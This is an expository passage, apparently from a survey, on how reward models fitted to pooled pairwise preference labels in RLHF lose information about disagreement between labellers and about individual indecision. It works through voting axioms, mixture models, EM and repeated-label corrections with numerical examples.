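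The summaries show that the Borda winner isn't always the worse choice. The short summary gives group B a utility of 4 and the other two groups 0, while the medium summary gives every group 1. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group would choose the medium summary and might not call it mediocre. This comparison requires a shared utility scale, just as the average does.

The Borda count is still not a good default, because its ranking can change with the sampling even if nobody's values do. But a departure from average utility is not necessarily an error. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with people whose values differ. Shirali and colleagues advise against treating a trained model as a representation of what a population values, even where averaging is appropriate and the estimates are good.

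### Voting rules as standards

Social choice theory, the study of how groups can reach decisions, offers standards for rankings, called axioms, that don't require a shared scale. Pareto optimality requires a to rank above b if everyone prefers a. Majority consistency requires an option to come first if more than half of voters rank it first. Condorcet consistency requires an option to come first if it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, the method returns that ranking. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the order of two options doesn't depend on a third.

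A Bradley–Terry fit with a free score for every option satisfies only the first of these when all pairs are sampled equally. Suppose 51 per cent of voters rank a first, b second and c third, while 49 per cent rank b first, c second and a third. Option a is the majority's favourite and beats both rivals, but it wins only 51 per cent of its comparisons on average. Option b wins 74.5 per cent, so the fit ranks it first. This violates all three majority axioms, although some people would side with the fit because b is the only option that nobody ranks last.

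Shirali and colleagues show that the fit violates independence, because adding a third response can reverse the order of the other two. They return to the two groups who give the first response utilities of 6 and 3, respectively, and the second response utilities of 1 and 9. With only these two available, the second response narrowly wins. If developers add a response that both groups rate 2, the first response has an average choice share of 62 per cent and the second 55 per cent, so the first now ranks higher.

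A score that is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one option above another that every voter prefers, and so fail Pareto optimality too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an example. A majority of voters prefer options with a high value on the first feature, so the fit gives that feature a positive weight. The example also includes an option c and a near-copy of it with slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Every voter prefers the copy, but c gets the higher score because the other comparisons largely determine the weights.

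Replacing the logistic loss with another standard loss doesn't help. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear score fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency under a broad class of convex losses, including the exponential and hinge losses. Training on majority preferences restores pairwise majority consistency, but any linear method that uses only majorities must fail Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues satisfy both axioms by adding Pareto optimality as an explicit constraint to a version of Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each option defeats by majority.

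### Majority labels and other losses

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails so many axioms. They argue that a pair usually gets only one label, which has the same effect on the fit as keeping only the majority's choice. The fit then follows Copeland's rule and ranks an option first if it beats every rival. For pairs with several labels, they recommend using the majority label.

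This is correct for the recorded labels, but a single label is a poor guide to what the majority prefers. In Xing's example of the overlooked flaw, most labellers prefer a to both b and c. With one label per pair, a wins both of its comparisons only 36 per cent of the time, and b wins both of its 35 per cent of the time. With many options, Copeland's rule on single labels gives almost the same result as the Borda count for the population, because the expected number of rivals an option defeats equals the sum of its choice shares when a random person labels each pair once. Copeland's rule therefore doesn't seem to explain RLHF's success.

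Taking a majority over many labels changes the rule, but it discards even more information about intensity, because a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split both become a unanimous result. In the summary example, the medium summary leads each rival by 50.3 to 49.7. After a true majority vote, it would win every comparison, and only the penalty on large scores would limit its lead.

Developers can also change the rule through the loss function. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) classifies the logistic, exponential and hinge losses as Borda-like and proposes two alternatives, one aimed at Copeland's rule and the other at Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual labels. For a label that favours a over b, the Kemeny loss is σ(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the score of a minus that of b and τ is a small positive number. The loss is near 1 if the scores contradict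 the label and near 0 if they agree with it. Unlike the logistic loss, it hardly increases as a contradiction gets larger. In Xing's example, with 100 labels per pair, the ranking a, b, c contradicts 92 labels and b, a, c contradicts 112, so Kemeny's rule puts a first.

The proposed Copeland loss also levels off, and it adds a penalty on the squared score gap. An and colleagues prove that for any single pair, the best gap favours the majority's choice, but their proof doesn't cover the case where the same scores must fit many pairs. If the penalty is very weak, the gaps become large and every contradicted label adds about the same amount to the loss, which is Kemeny's criterion and not Copeland's. If the penalty is strong, the gaps stay small, where the loss is nearly a straight line plus the squared penalty. The best scores are then proportional to each option's average margin of victory,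 which gives the same ranking as the Borda count. A developer who adopts this loss to avoid Borda could therefore get the Borda ranking anyway by setting the penalty too high.

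## Whether mixture and latent-class models can recover what pooling loses

A mixture model gives each response several scores, one for each class of labellers, whereas changing the loss function or the voting rule still leaves each response with one. Fitting the model means estimating the scores and each labeller's class at the same time. If this works, a developer learns what each class prefers and how strongly, relative to the noise in its choices. Whether it works depends largely on how many labels each person provides.

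### A sum over classes

In a latent-class model, each labeller belongs to one of several classes, but the dataset doesn't record which. Class k contains a fraction w(k) of the labellers and has its own score r(k,a) for each option a. Suppose a labeller gives several labels and chooses a(t) over b(t) in label t. The probability of all these labels together is

L = Σ w(k) Π σ(r(k,a(t)) − r(k,b(t)))

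where the sum runs over the classes, the product runs over the labeller's labels, and σ is the logistic function. Multiplying these probabilities for all labellers gives the likelihood of the dataset.

The sum is outside the product because a person stays in the same class from one label to the next. Suppose there are two equally large classes, and labellers choose between a concise and a detailed answer. Class 1 chooses the concise answer 90 per cent of the time and class 2 chooses it 20 per cent of the time, so the overall share is 55 per cent. The probability that a labeller chooses the concise answer all three times is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.2³, or 37 per cent. If each of the three labels came from a new person drawn at random, that probability would be only 17 per cent. The overall share is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of who gave which label.

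Economists developed such models to study consumers, whose tastes they could not observe directly. A mixed logit replaces the classes with a distribution, often a continuous one. For example, the weight people put on length might follow a normal distribution, in which case the sum over classes becomes an integral. Economists used early versions around 1980 to study demand for cars. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train later proved, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000), that a mixed logit with suitable variables and a suitable distribution can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. But a model this flexible may be able to fit the same pattern of choices in several ways.

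### Expectation–maximisation

The likelihood is awkward to maximise directly, because the logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into one term per class. The usual remedy is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The E-step uses Bayes' rule with the current scores and weights to calculate the probability that each labeller belongs to each class. The M-step refits each class's scores, counting every label in proportion to the probability that its labeller belongs to that class. It also sets each class's weight to the average of these probabilities over all labellers.

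Suppose the current guess is the two equal classes above. A labeller who chooses the concise answer once belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. If the labeller chooses it three times out of three, the probability is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.008), or 0.99. The table shows the E-step applied to 100 labellers who each gave three labels.

| Concise choices out of three | Labellers | Probability of class 1 | Expected members of class 1 |
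|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0.989 | 29.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.717 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.066 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 30 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 45.4, so the M-step lowers the weight of class 1 from 50 to 45 per cent. These 45.4 expected members account for 136 labels, of which 119 favour the concise answer, so the class's share of concise choices falls from 90 to 87 per cent. The same calculation for class 2 gives 31 concise choices out of 164, or 19 per cent. The next E-step starts from these new values. No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may settle on a solution that isn't the best, so practitioners commonly run it from several starting points.

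With one label per person, the algorithm learns nothing from this pair. Suppose 100 people give one label each and 55 choose the concise answer. Each of the 55 belongs to class 1 with probability 0.82, and each of the other 45 with probability 0.11. Class 1 then has 50 expected members, 45 of whom chose the concise answer, so the M-step returns the starting guess of 90 per cent. Starting guesses of 70 and 40 per cent would also stay the same, as would 55 per cent for both classes.

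Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this in general for a single pair. Anonymous forced choices determine the share of choices each answer receives, but not how much labellers differ in their tendency to choose it. If the same people answer twice, and their two answers are independent given each person's fixed tendency, the covariance of the answers equals the variance of those tendencies. In the example, counting a concise choice as 1 and a detailed one as 0, this covariance is 0.1225. It would be zero if every labeller had the same 55 per cent chance of choosing the concise answer.

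Research on consumers uses the same information. *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019) uses all of a person's choices to calculate the probability that they belong to each class. *Estimation, Prediction, and Assortment Optimization for Markov Chain Choice Models* (2026) modifies an earlier EM algorithm, which treated every purchase as independent, so that it groups purchases by customer. Grouping choices this way assumes that nobody changes class between choices, but a class could also be a temporary state of one person.

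### Recovering two classes from choice shares

Many preference datasets have few labels per person but cover many pairs. The pattern of choice shares across pairs can sometimes replace the missing information about labellers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) (a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*) proved this in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*. They assume that there are exactly two classes, that each class follows its own Bradley–Terry model, and that the exact choice share is known for every pair of at least five options. The shares then determine both sets of scores and the class weights, except for parameter values in a set of measure zero. (Swapping the names of the classes makes no difference.)

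Four options are not enough because they give fewer pairwise shares than there are unknowns. Each of the two classes has three free score differences, and the weight between the classes is also unknown, so there are seven unknowns but only six shares. Five options give ten shares for nine unknowns. Having more shares than unknowns doesn't prove that the solution is unique, because the equations are not linear. Zhang and colleagues rewrite them as polynomial equations and prove that if the number of solutions is right for one suitably chosen set of parameters, it is right for almost all. They then check one such set with computer algebra. Each further option adds two unknowns, which the new shares almost always determine.

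The exceptions include some natural cases. Suppose two equally large groups rate five options. In one population, the first group likes options a and b, the second dislikes both, and everyone is neutral about the rest. In another population, the first likes a and dislikes b, while the second does the opposite. If the likes and dislikes are equally strong, every choice share is 50 per cent in both populations. A developer who sees only the shares can't tell whether people who like a also like b.

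Zhang and colleagues consider such cases pathological and think practitioners can reasonably assume they don't occur. That is fair when the shares are known exactly, since parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce an exception. In practice, however, shares are estimated from a limited number of labels, and a population close to an exception is nearly as hard to identify. If two mixtures predict shares that differ by 0.1 percentage points on an evenly split pair, it takes about 250,000 labels on that pair for the difference to equal one standard error. The theorem does not establish how many labels an algorithm needs, which Zhang and colleagues leave open.

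They also leave open the case of three or more classes. By the same count of unknowns, three classes need at least seven options and ten classes need at least 21. Each prompt in a typical preference dataset has far fewer responses than that, so a reward model with several classes has to rely on features that connect different prompts. The theorem doesn't cover this. In a September 2026 survey, Fang and colleagues still call mixtures of Bradley–Terry models "notoriously difficult to analyze".

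### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

If a model can recover the scores of both classes, it can also recover the average utility gap between any two options, in units of choice noise. This average is the sum of the two classes' gaps, each multiplied by its class's weight. This seems to contradict the theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that no algorithm can always order options by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone.

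Their proof uses two options and a coin toss as the hidden context. Option a always has a utility of 0. In one population, b has a utility of 3 after heads and −1 after tails, so its average is 1. In the other, b has a utility of 1 after heads and −3 after tails, so its average is −1. Labellers always choose the option with the higher utility, so the labels split evenly between a and b in both populations. No algorithm can therefore tell the populations apart, as in the Pell Grant example.

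Zhang and colleagues exclude this example by requiring five options and Bradley–Terry noise. The noise matters because it makes win rates depend on the size of the utility gaps. If the labellers in the example followed Bradley–Terry models with these utilities, b would win 61 per cent of comparisons in the first population and 39 per cent in the second, so even this one share would show which option is better.

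Noise alone doesn't remove the impossibility, though, because Shirali and colleagues prove a version that also covers Bradley–Terry choices. Their result is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues. An impossibility theorem needs only one pair of populations with the same shares and opposite averages, and Zhang and colleagues allow such pairs as long as they have measure zero among two-class models. The population in Gölz and colleagues' lower bound is one of these exceptions. It has two Bradley–Terry classes, and its labels split evenly on every comparison.

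Which result matters more in practice depends on whether the population has two classes. If labellers differ in many ways, there may be as many sets of utilities as labellers, and the choice shares cannot determine them all. A two-class model will still produce estimates, but its classes may not correspond to any real groups.

### How many repeats average utility requires

A developer who doesn't want to assume a number of classes can ask each person the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times is enough. They use the choice model of Gölz and colleagues, in which a person whose utility for a is L higher than for b chooses a with probability σ(βL). They assume β is known but place no restriction on how L varies across people or tasks. For each sampled person and task,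 a developer observes d independent comparisons of one pair.

With one comparison per person, a large dataset gives the average of σ(βL), while the ranking depends on the average of L. Suppose β is 4, 20 per cent of people have a gap of 1 and the other 80 per cent have a gap of −0.2. The average gap is 0.04, so a is better on average. But the first group chooses a in 98 per cent of comparisons and the second in 31 per cent, so the overall choice share is 44 per cent. In a population where everyone had a gap of −0.056, the choice share would be the same, but b would be better.

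This reversal requires a lopsided population. If the gaps were spread symmetrically around a positive average, the share would always be above 50 per cent, because each person with a negative gap would have a counterpart with a larger positive one. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, aims to recover average utility under such symmetry assumptions. The Pell Grant example violates them because it is lopsided too.

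Repeated comparisons help because they reveal more about the distribution of choice probabilities. Let p be a person's probability of choosing a. The chance that this person chooses a in k comparisons out of k is p to the power k, so d comparisons per person reveal the population averages of p, p² and so on up to the power d. The utility gap is the log-odds of p divided by β, which Aiyer and Shao write as an infinite series:

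L = (1/β) Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k

where k runs from 1 upwards. With d comparisons per person, a developer can estimate the first d terms without bias. The omitted terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats needed to order two options correctly grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. In the lopsided example, the series up to d gives the wrong sign until d reaches 19.

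Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Two populations with the same averages of p, p², …, p^d therefore produce the same distribution of answers, no matter how many people are sampled. Because the log-odds is not a polynomial, its average can still differ between the two populations, and can even have opposite signs. The number of repeats, d, must be large enough for a polynomial of degree d to approximate the log-odds to within about Δ, and this number also grows with log(1/Δ).

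The estimation method also matters. The obvious approach is to fit each person's gap, restrict it to the possible range from −1 to 1 and average the results. This requires a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², because the restriction introduces a bias. If a person's true gap is 1, for example, the method cuts off estimates above 1 but keeps those below it, so the average is too low. One of the better methods replaces the log-odds with a difference of harmonic sums. If a wins W of d comparisons, the estimate is (H(W) − H(d − W))/β, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For three wins out of three, this gives 1.83/β, while the unrestricted log-odds would be infinite.

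Another method draws the number of comparisons at random for each person and gives more weight to the later terms of the series, which are observed less often. In synthetic experiments with five options, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task as Δ varied from 0.06 to 0.002. A few people still have to answer many times, and the number of people still has to grow with 1/Δ².

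The logarithm also leaves out a constant that depends strongly on β. The proof for the random method requires the bias to be at most an eighth of Δ. When Δ is 0.015, the proof's bound guarantees this with 17 comparisons if β is 1, but requires 229 if β is 4. When people choose consistently, a strong preference and a very strong one both produce nearly unanimous answers, so it takes many repeats to tell them apart.

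Few datasets come close to these numbers. Aiyer and Shao mention that Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, fewer than three per user, and we have no reason to expect a user's votes to concern the same pair of answers. The assumption that a person's repeated choices are independent is also doubtful. Someone who remembers choosing the concise answer a minute ago will probably choose it again, whether the preference is strong or weak. Gölz and colleagues' model allows one person's choices to be perfectly correlated, in which case repeating a question adds no information.

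### Two labels per person

Shirali and colleagues propose a cheaper correction that needs only two labels from each person. A standard fit treats the choice share as if it were the logistic function of the average utility gap, g. They add the next term of a Taylor expansion:

p(a,b) ≈ σ(g) + ½ σ''(g) V

where σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function and V is the variance of the utility gap across people. They prove that a broad class of estimators, which includes most practical ones, can't estimate V consistently from anonymous labels. With two labels from each person, they train a model to predict how often the same person makes two given choices. The labels can concern different prompts. Applying the model to two copies of the same pair gives the variance of people's choice probabilities, and dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic curve at g gives an estimate of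 V.

The correction works well for the classes that choose the concise answer 90 and 20 per cent of the time. Their utility gaps are 2.20 and −1.39, which average 0.41, but the pooled share of 55 per cent implies a gap of 0.20. Correcting the pooled gap with the variance of 0.1225 from the repeated labels gives about 0.42.

The correction does badly in the lopsided example, where the gaps are 4 and −0.8 in units of choice noise and their average is 0.16. The uncorrected fit gives −0.22, and the correction moves it to about −0.32, further from the truth. The correction uses only the average and the variance, so it can't account for the strong preferences all being on one side.

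Shirali and colleagues tested the correction on a synthetic problem with 40 possible responses and three groups. DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, although two other kinds of response had higher average utility. The corrected version favoured those two, and did so more clearly when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory suggests. The test population was symmetric, which probably helped.

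### Keeping only unanimous labels

With more information about labellers, Shirali and colleagues can recover average utility exactly, at least with unlimited data. They assume that the classes are equally large and follow Bradley–Terry models, and that every pair has one label from each class. Their method discards all pairs on which the classes disagree. For the two classes above, the probability that both choose the concise answer is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that both choose the detailed one is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The odds among unanimous pairs are therefore 2.25 to 1 in favour of the concise answer. The logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, which is the sum of the two classes' utility gaps, so the average gap is 0.41.

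This works because multiplying probabilities adds log-odds, whereas pooling averages the probabilities. The method also gives the right answer in the lopsided example, which has five equal classes, one with a gap of 4 and four with a gap of −0.8. The odds among unanimous pairs are 2.23 to 1 in favour of a, and a fifth of the logarithm of those odds is 0.16, the correct average gap. But the five classes agree only 1.3 per cent of the time, so the method discards nearly 99 per cent of the data.

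Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods, like DPO, whose loss depends on the two responses only through the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give them. If there are more than three classes, any such loss that recovers the best model for average utility must ignore every pair on which the classes disagree. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each class instead, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the dataset. This uses all the labels, but it requires more training and memory, and the developer has to know which class each labeller belongs to.

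### Language models with several rewards

Several systems for language models learn the classes from the labels. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) clusters labellers with a version of EM, fits one reward model per cluster, and then trains a single language model to do as well as possible for the cluster it serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this raised win rates over standard RLHF by more than 16 per cent on average, and by more than 33 per cent for minority groups.

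*The Sign Estimator* adapts the same clustering procedure to estimate average utility. The adapted version assigns each user to a single class instead of calculating probabilities, refits the scores, and repeats both steps until no user changes class. The estimate of average utility is the average of the class scores, weighted by the number of users in each class.

Assigning each labeller outright to one class is simpler, but it causes errors when labellers give few labels. With the two classes in the example and three labels each, every labeller who chooses the concise answer at least twice goes into class 1, including about 10 per cent of those who belong to class 2. Even with unlimited labellers, the estimated shares choosing the concise answer would be about 90 and 15 per cent instead of 90 and 20, so class 2 would look more opposed to concise answers than it is. More labels per person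 would reduce the error.

EM can also train language models directly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO, including work by Chidambaram and colleagues, that infer the classes while training a separate language model for each. The paper also reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that separating groups with systematically different preferences may require richer answers than pairwise labels, such as a choice among three options. Shirali and colleagues object that EM adds considerable complexity and comes without guarantees, and that identifying the classes requires further assumptions.

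*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning, which describes each person with continuous variables instead of a class. One network takes a few labels from a user and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes. The reward model then scores a response using both the text and these numbers. This resembles a mixed logit, with the first network replacing the E-step. For a new user, the system needs a few labels but no retraining. With too few labels, the distribution relies mostly on what is typical of other users, just as one concise choice leaves an 18 per cent chance that a labeller belongs to class 2.

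A method can recover less when it doesn't know which labeller made each choice. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues learn a collection of reward functions whose votes match the labellers' choice shares. If 62 per cent of labellers prefer one response to another, about 62 per cent of the reward functions should score it higher. They prove that a small collection can represent the shares accurately. The collection preserves disagreement that a single score would hide, but matching the shares doesn't identify the groups. In the example where every share is 50 per cent, a collection can match the shares equally well whether the same reward functions favour both a and b or different ones favour each.

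### One model for all classes

A developer who can tell which class a user belongs to can give each class its own model. Otherwise one model has to serve everyone, and the developer must again decide how to combine the classes. The mixture model at least makes this decision explicit, but it doesn't supply everything that each rule for combining them requires.

Serving the worst-off class, as *MaxMin-RLHF* does, brings back the problem of unknown constants. Choices reveal only the differences in reward between options within each class, so we can't tell from preference labels which class is worse off. The developer has to justify that comparison on other grounds.

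Average utility avoids this problem, but it depends on the class weights and on treating one unit of choice noise as equally important in both classes. With gaps of 2.20 and −1.39, the concise answer has the higher average if class 1 makes up more than 39 per cent of the population. In the EM example, class 1 had 45 per cent of the labellers after one round, so the average favours the concise answer. If only 20 per cent of the eventual users belonged to class 1, the average would favour the detailed answer by 0.67. A developer who knew both classes exactly would still have to decide whether the weights should reflect the labellers, the users or everyone the answers affect.

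## Whether incomparability in one person and disagreement across people are erased in the same way

The classes in a mixture model are usually groups of people, but the same formula could describe one person with several conflicting priorities. Fitting a single score erases both kinds of variation in the same way, by reducing each option to one number. But a person's indecision can disappear earlier, when developers collect or store the labels, while a disagreement between two people is still intact.

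### Three populations with the same score

Apesteguia and Ballester give an example that supports the idea of a single mechanism, with two options, a and b, and three populations. In the first, a third of the people choose a with probability 3/8 and the rest choose it with probability 3/4. In the second, everyone chooses a with probability 5/8. In the third, 5/8 of the people always choose a and 3/8 always choose b. The choice share of a is 5/8 in all three populations, so a single-score fit gives the same score gap between a and b each time, ln(5/3) or about 0.51.

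Apesteguia and Ballester measure the total variation in choices as the probability that two randomly drawn people, choosing once each, choose differently. In all three populations, a randomly drawn person chooses a with probability 5/8, so the total variation is 2 × 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/32, or about 47 per cent. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that a researcher can always calculate this total from aggregate data, however many sets of options people choose from.

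They also divide the total into two parts. For a single pair of options, the within-person part is the probability that a randomly drawn person gives different answers when asked the same question twice. In the first population, this probability is 15/32 for one type (2 × 3/8 × 5/8) and 12/32 for the other (2 × 3/4 × 1/4). The second type is twice as common, so the average is 13/32. The between-person part is twice the variance of the choice probability across people, which is 2/32 in this population.

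| Population | Within persons | Between persons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wavering types | 13/32 | 2/32 | 15/32 |
| One wavering type | 15/32 | 0 | 15/32 |
| Two decided camps | 0 | 15/32 | 15/32 |

A developer who knows only the choice share can work out the last column but not the other two. Apesteguia and Ballester write that any population's aggregate choices are "indistinguishable" from those of a population in which everyone behaves alike.

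Every individual in this example has a complete ranking at the moment of choice, even if it changes from one choice to the next, but the score calculation doesn't depend on those rankings being complete. If people in a fourth population couldn't rank a and b but chose a over b 5/8 of the time when they had to choose, the gap would again be 0.51. Halpern et al. and Shirali et al. both point out that pooled labels also look the same for an evenly divided population and an indifferent one.

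### Forced choices, missing names and single scores

Information is lost in three steps. The labeller has to choose one of the options on the form, the dataset omits who the labeller was, and a single score is then fitted to the data. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, describe the omission of labellers' identities as typical and note that it can leave as little as one bit per person.

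Disagreement between people remains in the data after a forced choice. If one person prefers a and another prefers b, each picks the option they prefer, and both labels are accurate. The disagreement disappears only when the developer drops the annotators' names or fits one score for everybody.

A person who finds the options incomparable has no accurate label to give. Benavoli and colleagues therefore call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start". The table compares four populations that all produce a choice share of 5/8 when forced to choose. Option a is the longer answer, and the middle column assumes that people press a "can't decide" button whenever it applies.

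| Population | One answer each, with a "can't decide" button | Forced choice, same question twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 prefer a, 3/8 prefer b | 5/8 a, 3/8 b | Nobody changes their answer |
| All prefer a but slip 3/8 of the time | 5/8 a, 3/8 b | 47% change their answer |
| All undecided, each picks a at random 5/8 of the time | All "can't decide" | 47% change their answer |
| All undecided, 5/8 always pick the longer answer and 3/8 always pick the shorter | All "can't decide" | Nobody changes their answer |

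The forced choice makes undecided people look like one of the other populations, depending on what they do when they cannot decide. If they pick at random, they look like people who make mistakes. If they follow a fixed habit, they look like two groups with firm and opposite preferences. In the last row, Apesteguia and Ballester's method would attribute all 15/32 of the variation to differences between people. This correctly describes their behaviour, but nobody in this population prefers either answer.

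Forced choices probably hide a lack of strict preference quite often. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, with at least one non-trivial indifference and typically more than three. The design assumes that people have complete rankings, so it would also classify as indifferent someone who picked two items because they were torn between them.

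The final step, reducing preferences to a single score, would erase incomparability even if the form had recorded it. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, a scalar reward cannot represent preferences that are incomplete because of incommensurable values. The person who can't choose between staying near an ailing parent and taking a post abroad may still be unable to choose if the post pays more. Giving the options equal scores in both cases would mean the post scores the same at either salary, although the person clearly prefers the higher one.

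Giving each option a single score erases both disagreement and incomparability, because one number cannot represent either. Forcing people to choose, by contrast, affects only those without a preference.

### What keeping the names restores

A developer who knows which labels came from the same person can learn a lot about disagreement from a few labels per person. Ge and colleagues assume that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that differ between people. They prove that two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of weights in the population, if the developer can choose which features to compare. With one comparison per person, the labels don't even determine how much the weights vary.

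Suppose half of one population likes long answers, the other half dislikes them, and nobody in it cares about anything else. A second population is divided in the same way over formality. Everyone compares two pairs of answers. In the first pair, a is longer and slightly more formal than b, and in the second, a is longer and slightly less formal. Each person in the first population picks a both times or b both times, while each person in the second picks a once and b once. Both pairs split evenly in both populations, so we can tell what people disagree about only if we know who gave which labels, though nobody has to answer the same question twice.

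These results concern people with definite weights. Ge and colleagues extend them to choices with random noise, but a noisy chooser still has a fixed utility for each response. Aiyer and Shao similarly assume that repeated answers are independent draws around one utility gap. Their method would therefore estimate a weak preference for response a in an undecided person who picks it 5/8 of the time, and more repeats would only make that estimate more precise.

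Allowing more than a choice between two responses can partly make up for not recording who gave each answer. Ge and colleagues show that one question per person is enough to determine the distribution if people answer only when they strongly prefer one response. Presumably, an undecided person would leave the question blank, and so would someone who considers the responses nearly equal. The method would treat both blanks as a small difference in utility, even if the undecided person thought a great deal was at stake.

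### What repeated labels can't separate

Asking the same question twice separates decided camps from people who waver. In Apesteguia and Ballester's example, no one in the decided camps would change their answer, but 41 per cent of the first population and 47 per cent of the second would. This matters in practice because Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical labeller routinely gives inconsistent scores to similar prompts.

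Asking a person the same question repeatedly doesn't show why their answer changes. A researcher could count every reversal as indifference, an approach that the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak considered in 1959. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports that they expected it "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". The paper tries to avoid this by searching for the ranking, with ties allowed, that best matches each person's choices. That limits how many ties the researcher infers, but a ranking with ties is still complete, so it can't describe someone who is torn between two options.

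Comparisons with a third option can help distinguish indecision from indifference, as in Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for indecision. The person always chooses the higher-paid post abroad over the original one, but sometimes chooses staying near the parent over the higher-paid post, so they aren't indifferent between staying and the original post. This inference needs only repeated pairwise choices from one person.

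Detecting incomparability also requires knowing who made each choice. Suppose half of a population ranks staying first, the higher-paid post second and the original post third, while the other half ranks the higher-paid post first, the original post second and staying third. Staying then wins half the time against either post, and the higher-paid post always beats the original. The undecided person's choices have the same shares, but everyone in this population has a complete ranking. Because this pattern is evidence of indecision when it comes from one person but of disagreement when it comes from many, removing the names also removes the evidence of incomparability in forced choices.

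Some people's choices never show that they are undecided. Someone who always picks the longer answer when undecided never reverses a choice, and their choices on such questions form a complete ranking by length. Making the other answer longer would change their choice, but it would also change the choice of someone who really values length. If these two people always choose alike, no number of forced choices can distinguish them.

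Other behaviour might distinguish incomparability from indifference. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to infer incomparability when a person would pay a small price to postpone the decision. Someone who is indifferent has little reason to pay, since nothing they learn while waiting is likely to matter to them. People could also be asked directly, but Wang warns that a button for incommensurable options works only if they can tell incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference. Recovering incomparability after a forced choice is therefore harder than recovering disagreement across people, which requires only a record of who made each choice.

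### What the fit averages

When people disagree, the fit averages over labellers, weighting each by the number of labels they give. Suppose that in the population of two decided camps, each member of the smaller camp gives two labels and each member of the larger gives one. The share for a is then 5/11, or 45 per cent, and b gets the higher score. The developer can correct this by weighting each person equally, which brings the share back to 5/8.

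There is no similar correction for one undecided person. The standard description of an incomplete preference is a set of complete rankings, where the person prefers one option to another only if all the rankings agree. A population has the same structure, because the comparisons on which everyone agrees also form an incomplete ranking. But a definite number of people in a population hold each ranking, while nothing about an undecided person determines how much each of their rankings should count.

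In the choice between the two kidney patients, any weight on years of life between 0.35 and 0.55 is again permissible, with the rest on dependants, and a is the better choice if the weight on years is above 0.44. If all permissible weights counted equally, a would win, because about 56 per cent of the range lies above 0.44.

But one could equally describe the same range by how much dependants count for each unit of weight on years. This ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.86, and a is better if the ratio is below 1.29. Only 45 per cent of that range favours a, so b would now win. The permissible trade-offs are the same in both calculations, but the majority depends on the scale used to describe them, a problem that doesn't arise when counting people.

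A fit to the undecided person's labels still has to use some set of weights, and these come from how the person happened to choose. Features of the question can influence those choices. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* cites experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues, including one about two programmes for dealing with a polluted beach. People's preferences differ systematically depending on whether they are asked to choose a programme or to fill in a missing figure that would make both equally attractive. Changing only the description of the options can also shift preferences in a predictable direction. If a form lists years of life first, and this makes an undecided labeller think mostly about years, the fitted weights will partly reflect the layout of the form.

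*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that fundamental values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, a utility function must weight these values arbitrarily, switch between conflicting orderings, or leave some values out. A fitted reward score always produces a single ranking, so it can't switch between orderings and must either weight the values arbitrarily or leave some out.

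This contrast between people and priorities is easy to overstate. The wording of a question can also influence people with firm preferences, and developers choose whose labels to collect. The weights in a population also depend partly on convention, because someone must decide whether to count labellers, users or everyone the answers affect. Once they have decided, however, the dataset can have the wrong proportions, and a better sample can correct them. An undecided person may have no correct weighting of priorities for a dataset to match. Averaging over many layouts would remove the effect of any one layout, but the result would still depend on which layouts the developer included.

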